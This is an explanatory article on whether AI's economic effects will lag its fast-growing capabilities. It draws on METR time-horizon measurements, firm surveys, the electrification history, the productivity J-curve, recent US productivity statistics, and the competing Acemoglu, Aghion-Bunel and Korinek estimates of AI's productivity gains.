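# Why economists expect AI's economic impact to lag its capabilities, and whether it could still arrive suddenly

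## Why can AI improve quickly while the economy changes slowly?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly and fairly steadily on tests of what they can do, but their measured effects on productivity and output remain small or disputed. Many economists expect this gap, because electricity and the computer also took decades to change the economies that adopted them. Other researchers think AI could break the pattern and bring abrupt change or very fast growth. The two groups disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "impact" means.

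### Capability and use

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks capability with the time horizon, which measures the tasks a model can finish by how long they take a human expert. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the measure to longer and harder tasks. Recent models can finish tasks that take an expert about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The figure was about one hour in March 2025. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

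These lengths are in human working time. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long each task takes a skilled professional, mostly by paying people to attempt it. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A horizon of one working week therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

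The estimated doubling time for AI time horizons looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

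A larger reservation is that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers a computer can score. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job: the human times are for newcomers rather than people who know the project; horizons vary greatly between fields; and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use.

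Data from inside AI companies support this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, even though these firms have the best models and strong reasons to use them. Naam converted the benchmark figures from a different capability index, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

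The best evidence on how ordinary firms use AI comes from *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). Working with central banks, they surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI, most commonly to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives personally used it in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. About nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

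The same executives expected a larger effect over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. On those averages, about half of the productivity gain would come from higher output and half from employing fewer people. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%.

Some of the contrast arises because the survey and the capability trend cover different periods. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and for most of the three years the executives were looking back on, the available models were far weaker. The executives could not have reported on the models of late 2026. The survey result also has several possible explanations. It may be too early for effects to show. Firms may be making investments that the productivity figures miss, which is the idea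 behind the productivity J-curve. Or AI may affect too little of the work to matter much, as the economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated.

### What productivity measures

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with the combined input of labour and capital, so its growth is whatever the growth of those inputs does not explain. Economists usually calculate it as

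TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × growth in hours).

A hypothetical print shop's staff work 1,000 hours and produce 10,000 posters, or 10 an hour. The next year, the shop has 15% more machinery and prints 10,600 posters in the same number of hours, so labour productivity has risen by 6%. If a third of the shop's income goes to capital, the extra machinery accounts for about 5 percentage points of that rise, and total factor productivity (TFP) has grown by only about 1%.

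Output per hour and TFP can therefore show different effects from AI. Building many data centres adds to a country's capital, which can raise output per hour without changing TFP much. Yotzov and colleagues used a third measure, sales per employee, which also rises if staff work longer hours or the firm raises its prices. A forecast of "higher productivity" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to.

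### Timing, abruptness and size

People often confuse three aspects of AI's forecast impact: when it comes, how abruptly it comes, and how large it is. Suppose AI raises a country's output by 10% by 2045. That fixes the size and the end date, but not how abruptly the gain comes. If it builds up evenly from 2025, it adds about 0.5% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. If it all comes in the last three years, it adds more than 3% a year, which would be easy to see.

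So evidence on one question often leaves the others open. An effect can be very large even if it comes after a long delay or builds up slowly enough for people to adapt, and a sudden effect can be modest. The executives' 1.4% estimate covers the size of the gain over three years, but not how it would be spread across those years or what would happen afterward.

### Why adoption takes time

The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its being widely and intensively used. It mainly affects when the economic impact arrives. Adoption begins when a product becomes available at a price that firms will pay. People then try it, usually on small jobs that it can do without disturbing other work. Some of them move on to intensive use, in which the technology takes over a large part of their core work. Finally, the firm changes its jobs, workflows and products to suit what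 the technology does well. The argument is that much of the gain comes only in this last stage, because until then, speeding up one step mostly leaves the rest of the process as slow as before.

Most firms in the four-country survey had tried AI but gone little further. Executives used it for an hour and a half a week, so even if it doubled their pace during that time, it would save only about 4% of a 40-hour week. Other workers, such as programmers, may use AI far more. In the survey, 69% of executives said their firm already used AI, and only 75% expected it to be doing so within three years. If the productivity gain they expect occurs, nearly all of it has to come from deeper use in firms that already use AI.

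The classic case is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even if only one of them was working. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the factory's layout unchanged. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in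 the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one section without stopping the rest. These changes suited new factories best, and owners were slow to scrap old ones that still made money. Productivity growth in American manufacturing finally jumped in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration in total factor productivity to the spread of these motors.

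David was responding to a puzzle about computers that the economist Robert Solow had noted in a 1987 book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo. Economists call both computers and dynamos general-purpose technologies, meaning that they spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. In the mid-1990s American labour productivity began growing about twice as fast as before, and the faster growth lasted about a decade. Economists gave computing much of the credit.

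These cases show that a long quiet period can come before a large effect, but not that a large effect will follow. David and Solow were discussing technologies that turned out to matter, and a technology that never had much effect would also have been missing from the statistics in its early years.

In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags ranged from over a century for steamships and motor ships to less than two decades for personal computers, and newer technologies generally arrived sooner. The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI in rich countries because it includes many poor countries that adopted technologies late. It also measures the time from a technology's invention to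 its arrival in a country, while the argument about AI is mostly about the stages after arrival.

### How gradual adoption can look sudden

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again once few non-users are left. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. If 1% of firms use a technology intensively at the start and this ratio doubles every year, the share of firms using it intensively reaches 14% after four years, 72% after eight, and 98% after twelve.

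Now suppose that output would rise by 10% if every firm used the technology intensively, and that the gain is proportional to the share of firms that do. The technology adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in the first four years and about 1.5 in the next four. Someone who saw only the growth figures might conclude that something had happened in the fifth year, such as a breakthrough or a new policy, even though adoption followed the same rule throughout. This differs from a threshold, where a small further improvement causes a large change.

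The faster the ratio doubles, the more sudden the middle stretch looks. In David's figures for factory motors, it doubled about every five years. At that rate, going from 14% to 72% would take nearly twenty years. That is fast for economic history, but few people living through it would have called it sudden.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

AI differs from electricity in ways that could shorten the lag. To electrify, a factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building. A firm can mostly use AI on the computers it already owns, because the costly equipment sits in someone else's data centre. This probably helps explain why firms have been quick to experiment with it. Unlike electric motors, AI may also help with its own adoption, by writing the software that connects it to a firm's older systems, organising scattered records and training staff.

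But cheap equipment speeds up the early stages most, and David attributes the long delay to reorganisation. Some of that work is specific to AI. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, whereas an experienced employee relies on years of conversations and habits that nobody has written down. A firm that wants AI to do that employee's job has to supply this knowledge in some form and decide who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. Fast progress may encourage some firms to wait, because a process built around this year's model could need rebuilding next year.

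In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed more than progress in capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Faster discovery alone would therefore bring a treatment to patients only somewhat sooner.

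In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect the resulting economic transformation to take decades. This is their judgement about the likeliest course, and they give no probability for it. They describe the essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition.

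The two sides disagree about whether AI can also do the work of reorganising. If it only speeds up tasks inside existing firms and agencies, past lags are a reasonable guide. If it can also manage a firm's reorganisation, or simulate part of what clinical trials now test in patients, better capabilities shorten the lag as well. Kapoor and colleagues leave some room for this. They treat a bottleneck as the starting point for analysis, and ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer and how regulators might change their procedures. In their view, the length of the lag depends partly on what institutions choose to do. Even with a better model, though, regulators would still have to be persuaded that a simulation can substitute for a trial.

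## What is the productivity J-curve, and has it turned upward?

Weak productivity figures could partly reflect a measurement error. When firms adopt a new technology, they spend time and money redesigning processes and training staff. This work creates intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, and official statistics leave much of it out. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018; final journal version 2021) models the resulting error.

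Statisticians count a new machine as output when someone makes it and as capital while someone uses it, but they miss many intangible assets at both stages. While firms are building these assets, part of what they produce goes uncounted, so measured productivity growth is too low. Once the assets are in use, they help produce ordinary goods, but statisticians attribute the extra goods to greater efficiency, so measured growth is too high. On a chart, the error first dips below zero and later rises above it, roughly like a J.

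### A worked example

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For one year, ten of them stop producing to redesign the firm's processes, so output falls to 90. The ten then return to production, and the 100 workers together make 115 units a year.

The official figures show output per worker falling by 10% and then jumping by 28%. But in the year of the redesign, the firm produced a new process as well as 90 units. If the process was worth the ten units that the workers who designed it would otherwise have made, the firm's total output was still 100 and productivity never fell. It rose by 15% the following year. The statistics end up at the right level, 115 units for 100 workers, but only after showing a slump and a boom.

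TFP needs a further correction. The extra 15 units come from a new asset, the redesigned process. Counting that asset as capital would attribute the 15 units to it and leave TFP unchanged. The official calculation shows the same workers and machines producing more, so the whole gain appears as TFP growth.

### The growth-accounting equation

Adding the missing output and the missing input to the usual formula for TFP growth gives

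true TFP growth = (1 − η) × (measured TFP growth − s × growth of intangible capital) + η × growth of intangible investment.

Here η (eta) is intangible investment as a share of true output (measured output plus that investment), and s is the return on intangible capital as a share of measured output. The last term adds the output that statisticians miss, and the term containing s subtracts the contribution of the capital they miss.

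When a technology is new, firms own little of the intangible capital that goes with it, so s is small. But their investment in that capital may be growing very fast, which makes the last term large. Later, investment growth slows while the accumulated capital earns more. The table gives invented figures for each stage.

| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Intangible investment, share of true output (η) | 4% | 6% |
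| Growth of intangible investment | 30% | 3% |
| Return on intangible capital, share of measured output (s) | 1% | 8% |
| Growth of intangible capital | 20% | 8% |
| Measured TFP growth | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| True TFP growth | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Measured growth quadruples, although true growth is the same throughout.

In practice there is a complication. Statisticians seldom observe what capital earns, so they usually assume that it receives all the income that does not go to labour. That wrongly assigns some of the return on intangible capital to machines and buildings, and partly offsets the original error. For their estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used a simpler version, which assumes that intangible and measured capital grow at the same rate:

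true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of intangible investment − growth of capital).

The correction is large when intangible investment is growing much faster than the capital stock. It can be small for a mature kind of investment, even if firms spend heavily on it.

### Estimating investment that nobody counted

The worked example valued the new process at its cost of ten units, but a process that yields 15 extra units every year is worth far more. To value such assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at share prices. If a firm's computers cost $1 million but add $3 million to its market value, they count the other $2 million as intangible assets that accompany the computers. Economists call the ratio of market value to the cost of measured assets Tobin's q.

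The national accounts already treat research and development (R&D), software and computers as capital, so the economists tried to estimate the uncounted assets that go with them. For R&D, they compared American listed firms from 1962 to 2017. An extra dollar of ordinary assets went with about one extra dollar of market value, while an extra dollar of R&D capital went with $1.50 to $2.80, depending on what else they controlled for. They had no similar data for hardware and software, so they relied mainly on an earlier study that had found about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, give or take $8. They used $10 in their main calculation and tried values as low as $2. The choice matters because $10 implies $9 of uncounted assets for each dollar of computer capital, while $2 implies only $1.

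Under the main assumption, true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. Most of the difference came from software. R&D contributed little because spending on it had been growing steadily for decades.

These results do not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, while corrected growth fell from 2.20% to 0.71%. The correction raises growth in both periods but makes the slowdown slightly larger.

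For AI, the same economists could offer only a rough calculation. American GDP growth in 2010–2017 was about 0.55 percentage points a year lower than in 2000–2007, equivalent to $107 billion of output in 2017. They put annual corporate investment in AI at $26–39 billion. To account for the shortfall, each dollar of AI investment would have needed to be accompanied by $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment. They thought this was plausible for 2017, but AI investment had been too small in earlier years to explain much of the shortfall. They called the effects small but growing.

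None of this means that a boom will follow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the error doesn't have to follow a J shape mathematically. They expect one because firms have to build intangible assets before using them. If the redesigned process in the example had turned out to be useless, the firm would have lost ten units of output and gained nothing. Even when the investment succeeds, part of the later surge in measured TFP is measurement error. The wait can also be long. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the J-curve for software began in the 1990s and that firms were still in the building phase in 2017.

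### Has the harvest begun?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Revised employment figures had cut job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace, so he reasoned that each worker must have been producing more. He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

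The official estimates were somewhat lower. In early March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour grew by an annual average of 2.2% in 2025, and by 2.8% between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025. Later that month it cut these figures to 2.1% and 2.5%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Brynjolfsson's 2.7% is close to the fourth-quarter figure but well above the annual average. The annual average was also down from 3.0% in 2024, according to Trading Economics' *US Q3 Productivity Growth Confirmed at 2-Year High*.

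Quarterly productivity growth in the United States has varied widely in 2026. The annual rate was 1.4% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and 3.6% in the third, which the Bureau reported in a release that also included the yearly revision of the national accounts. Growth compared with the same quarter a year earlier was steadier, at 2.2% in the second quarter and 2.1% in the third, the latter from the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. American productivity is growing faster than it did in the decade before 2025, but these figures do not show it accelerating.

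### Other explanations for the faster growth

Output per hour can rise for reasons unrelated to technology. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thinks most of the recent rise reflects hiring after the pandemic. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have since let their workforces shrink relative to output. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed.

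That pattern alone would also fit a technology that replaces labour, so Luck compared industries. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted that slowdown or faster productivity growth. One of the six used about two million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. However, the published industry data ended in 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence about the much stronger models that followed.

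Luck also cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for utilisation, meaning how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. It rose by just 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%. This near-zero TFP growth fits poorly with the harvest claim, because under the J-curve model measured TFP growth should be too high during a harvest. It would be unsurprising if firms were still in the investment phase. However, the figure covers only one year, and the adjustment is itself an estimate.

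Spending on AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much building and equipping data centres had added to demand. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because roughly three-quarters of it went on imports. The stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%.

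Furman left productivity gains from AI out of the simulation. Furman sees signs of a small increase, but calls them "debatable and not large". The 0.6% is therefore an estimate of extra demand, not evidence that firms are using AI well. Extra demand can make productivity look better for a while if firms meet it by working their existing staff harder.

Federal Reserve staff also found that AI's effect on total productivity growth appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They expect large and lasting effects eventually. Daniel Rock, who helped develop the J-curve, accepts that generative AI is too new to show up in national statistics, but thinks the machine learning of the 2010s probably does, and attributes the gains to it (McAfee, 2026, *AI-driven Productivity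 Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*). That would fit the timing of the pickup, though Luck's comparison of industries gives it little support. Brynjolfsson, Rock and McAfee also have a commercial interest in the question because they co-founded a company that helps firms adopt AI.

The most encouraging figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that output per worker there grew by 13.7% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. Growth in the sector has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so about six percentage points of the increase are unusual. Since the sector produces roughly a twentieth of American GDP, that would add about 0.3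 points to national growth. This is large enough to matter, and the data are more recent than Luck's. But output per worker also rises when firms install more equipment, and much of the new equipment is going into the sector's data centres.

Overall, the evidence fits an early effect in a few industries better than a harvest across the economy. A harvest would also require earlier investment, but Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

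### Is the J-curve hard to refute?

The economist Torsten Slok, whom Ma also quotes, wrote that there may be a J-curve effect for AI, then added, "Maybe not." Productivity figures would be weak if firms were investing heavily in a valuable technology, but also if the technology had little value. If supporters of the J-curve can attribute weak figures to investment and strong ones to the returns on it, no productivity figure could count as evidence against them.

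The theory is easier to test with a figure for how much investment is hidden. Suppose AI had raised American output by 3% over three years, and none of the gain appeared in official figures. Leaving aside any return on earlier investment, the share of total output that firms put into uncounted assets would have to have risen by about 3 percentage points. That is about $1 trillion a year, more than the $840 billion that Furman estimates for data centres and the computing and communications equipment inside them. If this extra investment used the same mix of labour and capital as other production, it would take up a little over an hour of every worker's 40-hour week. Surveys could ask firms how much time their staff spend on redesigning work, preparing data and training. If the answer were a few minutes a week, uncounted investment would be too small to hide a gain of that size.

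Share prices could also help in estimating intangible capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a new technology does not yet qualify as general-purpose if investment in it does not bring substantial intangible assets. But share prices reflect what investors hope for, so in a bubble this method would overstate the capital. Furman notes that seven companies central to the AI buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's launch, while the rest of the market rose by about half. It would be more informative to look at companies that use AI than at those that sell it, and to check whether any extra value lasts through a fall in the market.

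The clearest test would follow individual firms over several years. Under the J-curve, a firm that reorganises around AI should first fall behind similar firms in measured output per hour, then overtake them. If AI has little value, the firm should fall behind and at best catch up again. Early adopters are often already better managed, so a fair comparison would need some firms to have started earlier for reasons unrelated to management, such as when a supplier's contract ended.

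National figures are less precise, but the computer boom suggests what to look for. Luck notes that American output grew by about 5% a year between 1995 and 2000, compared with a norm of 3%, and that productivity rose too. The case that AI investment is paying off would be stronger if output growth sped up similarly, measured TFP rose even after adjusting for utilisation, and the industries that use AI most led the gains.

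A time limit would help too, given how long the J-curve for software has lasted. Brynjolfsson has accepted one in a bet with the economist Robert Gordon. As McAfee explains, Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely because the average in the 2010s was only 1.1%. The bet covers output per hour, whatever the cause, so Brynjolfsson could win because of changes in hiring after the pandemic. He could also lose even if AI brings large gains in the 2030s, since the bet will have ended by then.

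## How large do economists expect the effect to be, and why do their figures differ?

The J-curve suggests that AI's gains could be larger than the statistics show. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, argues that the gains themselves will be small. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Two French economists put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years.

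### From cheaper tasks to national productivity

Acemoglu uses a task-based model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. AI makes some of the tasks cheaper. To work out what this does to national productivity, he relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, known as Hulten's theorem. When tasks become cheaper, TFP rises by the saving on each task, weighted by how much of GDP goes on it:

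TFP growth ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × percentage fall in its cost).

If a country spends 2% of its GDP on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.2%. Economists can calculate this without knowing how bookkeeping fits in with other work, because the price firms pay for it already reflects what a little more of it is worth to them.

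That is only true if markets are competitive and prices are not badly distorted, for instance by monopolies. The theorem also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. It is exact only for small changes, because a large change alters the shares. If bookkeeping became almost free, firms might spend so little on it that further savings would hardly matter.

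In Acemoglu's calculation, tasks that AI could speed up account for $20 of every $100 of GDP. Using AI would be profitable for 23% of those tasks, or $4.60. Labour makes up 53.5% of their cost, or $2.46, and AI would save 27% of that, or 66 cents. Total factor productivity (TFP) would therefore rise by 0.66%.

GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity, because firms buy extra equipment when productivity improves. Acemoglu put the GDP gain at roughly 0.9% to 1.2% over ten years, or 1.4% to 1.6% if AI sets off an investment boom.

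Acemoglu considers even 0.66% too high. Early studies of AI at work mostly covered easy-to-learn tasks, such as writing a standard piece of code, with results that are easy to check. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn, because the right decision depends on the patient and there may be no clear measure of success. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on hard-to-learn tasks, which lowers his estimate to 0.53%. For example, the estimate would fall by about that much if a quarter of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on it. METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgement supports the distinction.

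### Where the four inputs come from

The 20% share of tasks exposed to AI comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model of GPT-4's generation could at least halve the time a task takes. Actual use may soon overtake that figure. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a measure based on work-related use of Anthropic's Claude models. By late 2025, tasks with significant use made up about 14% of American working time, even though the measure gives only half weight to tasks where Claude merely assisted. The paper sets the eventual ceiling at 62%, the share of employment in managerial, professional, sales and office jobs.

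The 23% is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who found that using AI would save American firms money on only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object in *AI and Growth* (2024) that other kinds of AI may be profitable for a different share of tasks. They also point out that the figure reflects costs at the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. In the vision study's own projections, the profitable share reaches about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year.

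Acemoglu put the saving on each task at 27%, the average of the gains found in two experiments, 40% among professionals using ChatGPT for writing and 14% among customer service staff. He left out a study that found a 56% gain among programmers because it tested such a narrow task. Newer evidence has changed his figure for task savings less than his other inputs. Korinek and colleagues start from productivity gains of 35% to 57%, based on field trials and on firms at the forefront of AI use. Gains of that size would cut the labour needed for a task by about 26% to 36%, so Acemoglu's 27% is at the low end. An estimate based on conversations with Claude is far higher, at roughly a fivefold gain.

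Economists have argued least about the labour share, which matters because Acemoglu counts only savings on labour. The estimate in the April 2024 draft was 0.71%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It differs because the draft used a labour share of 57% instead of 53.5%.

### Ten times the answer from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel assume that AI can affect 60% of tasks, that using it pays for half of those, and that it saves 40% of the labour cost. They keep the 57% labour share from Acemoglu's draft:

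0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8%.

That is about 0.68 percentage points a year. Four inputs explain the whole tenfold gap with Acemoglu's calculation: the higher exposure multiplies the result by 3, the higher profitable share by about 2.2, the larger saving by 1.5 and the labour share by just under 1.1. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* also traces the disagreement to the inputs. When Aghion and Bunel combined the lowest and highest values they found in the literature, the annual gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

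The largest multiplier has the weakest basis. The 60% comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities jobs require, instead of rating individual tasks. The study measured a share of jobs or tasks, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the share of GDP was similar. They also apply a 40% saving to all the exposed work, although the experiments covered writing, programming and customer service. If the additional tasks are mostly hard for AI to learn, the average saving should fall as the exposed share rises. However, their assumption that 50% of exposed tasks are profitable to automate is easier to defend than a share fixed at 23%.

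They also estimated the effect without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI matches the computer boom in the United States, it will add about 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and if it matches electrification in Europe, about 1.3 points. This avoids disputes over the formula's inputs, but it assumes that AI is comparable to those two technologies, which is much of what economists dispute.

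### Inputs that change over time

Korinek and colleagues use a version of Acemoglu's formula in which AI's reach, its use and the gain per task can all grow to work out three scenarios for the start of 2030. The scenarios are not forecasts, and the economists assign them no probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published the study.

The table puts all the estimates in the same form. Korinek and colleagues measure the productivity gain per task in logarithms, so 0.30 means a 35% rise and 0.80 means that productivity more than doubles.

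| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Saving or gain per task | Labour share | TFP gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, ten years | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2030 | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% |
| Substantial, 2030 | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.2% |
| Extreme, 2030 | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 14.4% |

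The modest scenario uses almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate but reaches his ten-year gain by 2030. When Korinek and colleagues solved their model exactly, the TFP gain in the extreme scenario was 13.4%, fairly close to the formula's answer. So within this model, the formula's requirement that changes be small matters much less than the choice of inputs.

GDP ends up 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the last year before 2030, the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% in the three scenarios, compared with 2% without AI. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also add capital, and in the extreme scenario they add a great deal. GDP in that scenario would be only 21% higher if capital were much harder to expand than the economists assume, and 43% higher if investors supplied any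 amount at today's rate of return.

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. They start from the same point in mid-2026, when AI can affect 14% of tasks and people use it about a tenth of the time on those tasks. AI therefore does about 1.4% of the economy's work, and by the formula it should so far have raised TFP by only 0.25% to 0.4% in total. The March revision to productivity growth during 2025 was about as large, so official statistics can't reliably detect the effect.

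The same formula, applied to the three scenarios' inputs, gives TFP gains of about 0.4%, 0.9% and 2.7% for the end of 2027, and 0.7%, 3.2% and 14.4% two years later. Today's muted figures fit all three paths, so they are not evidence for or against the extreme one. The paths diverge late partly because Korinek and colleagues chose the values for 2030 and joined them to the common starting point with S-shaped curves.

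Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, which is closest to the modest scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, economists who commented on a draft, including Acemoglu, disagreed about the realistic range. Some saw the extreme case as more of a thought experiment, while others thought AI's visible effects already exceeded the modest case. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the results.

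### What people forecast when asked

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, March 2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts from five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with unusually accurate records, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was annual GDP growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. If AI accounted for all of the half-point difference from the medium-run figure, it would add about 5% to GDP over ten years, several times Acemoglu's estimate.

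The groups made these forecasts without assuming that AI would stall. On average, the economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the moderate case, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. Even in the rapid case, the experts expected economic growth of only about 4% a year, and the economists 3.5%.

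Economists and AI company staff disagree less than their public reputations suggest. The typical AI company employee in this survey forecast the same growth as the typical economist, although the heads of AI companies may predict a transformed economy. Forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Even with equal medians, a minority in one group could expect far faster growth, and the respondents had not seen the models released later in 2026.

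The 4% figure looks low beside the extreme scenario, where growth passes 15% even though AI does only about half of today's cognitive work. Different assumptions about adoption probably explain much of the gap. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or difficulty fitting it into existing work might delay its use. Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 people will use AI for 60% of the work it can affect.

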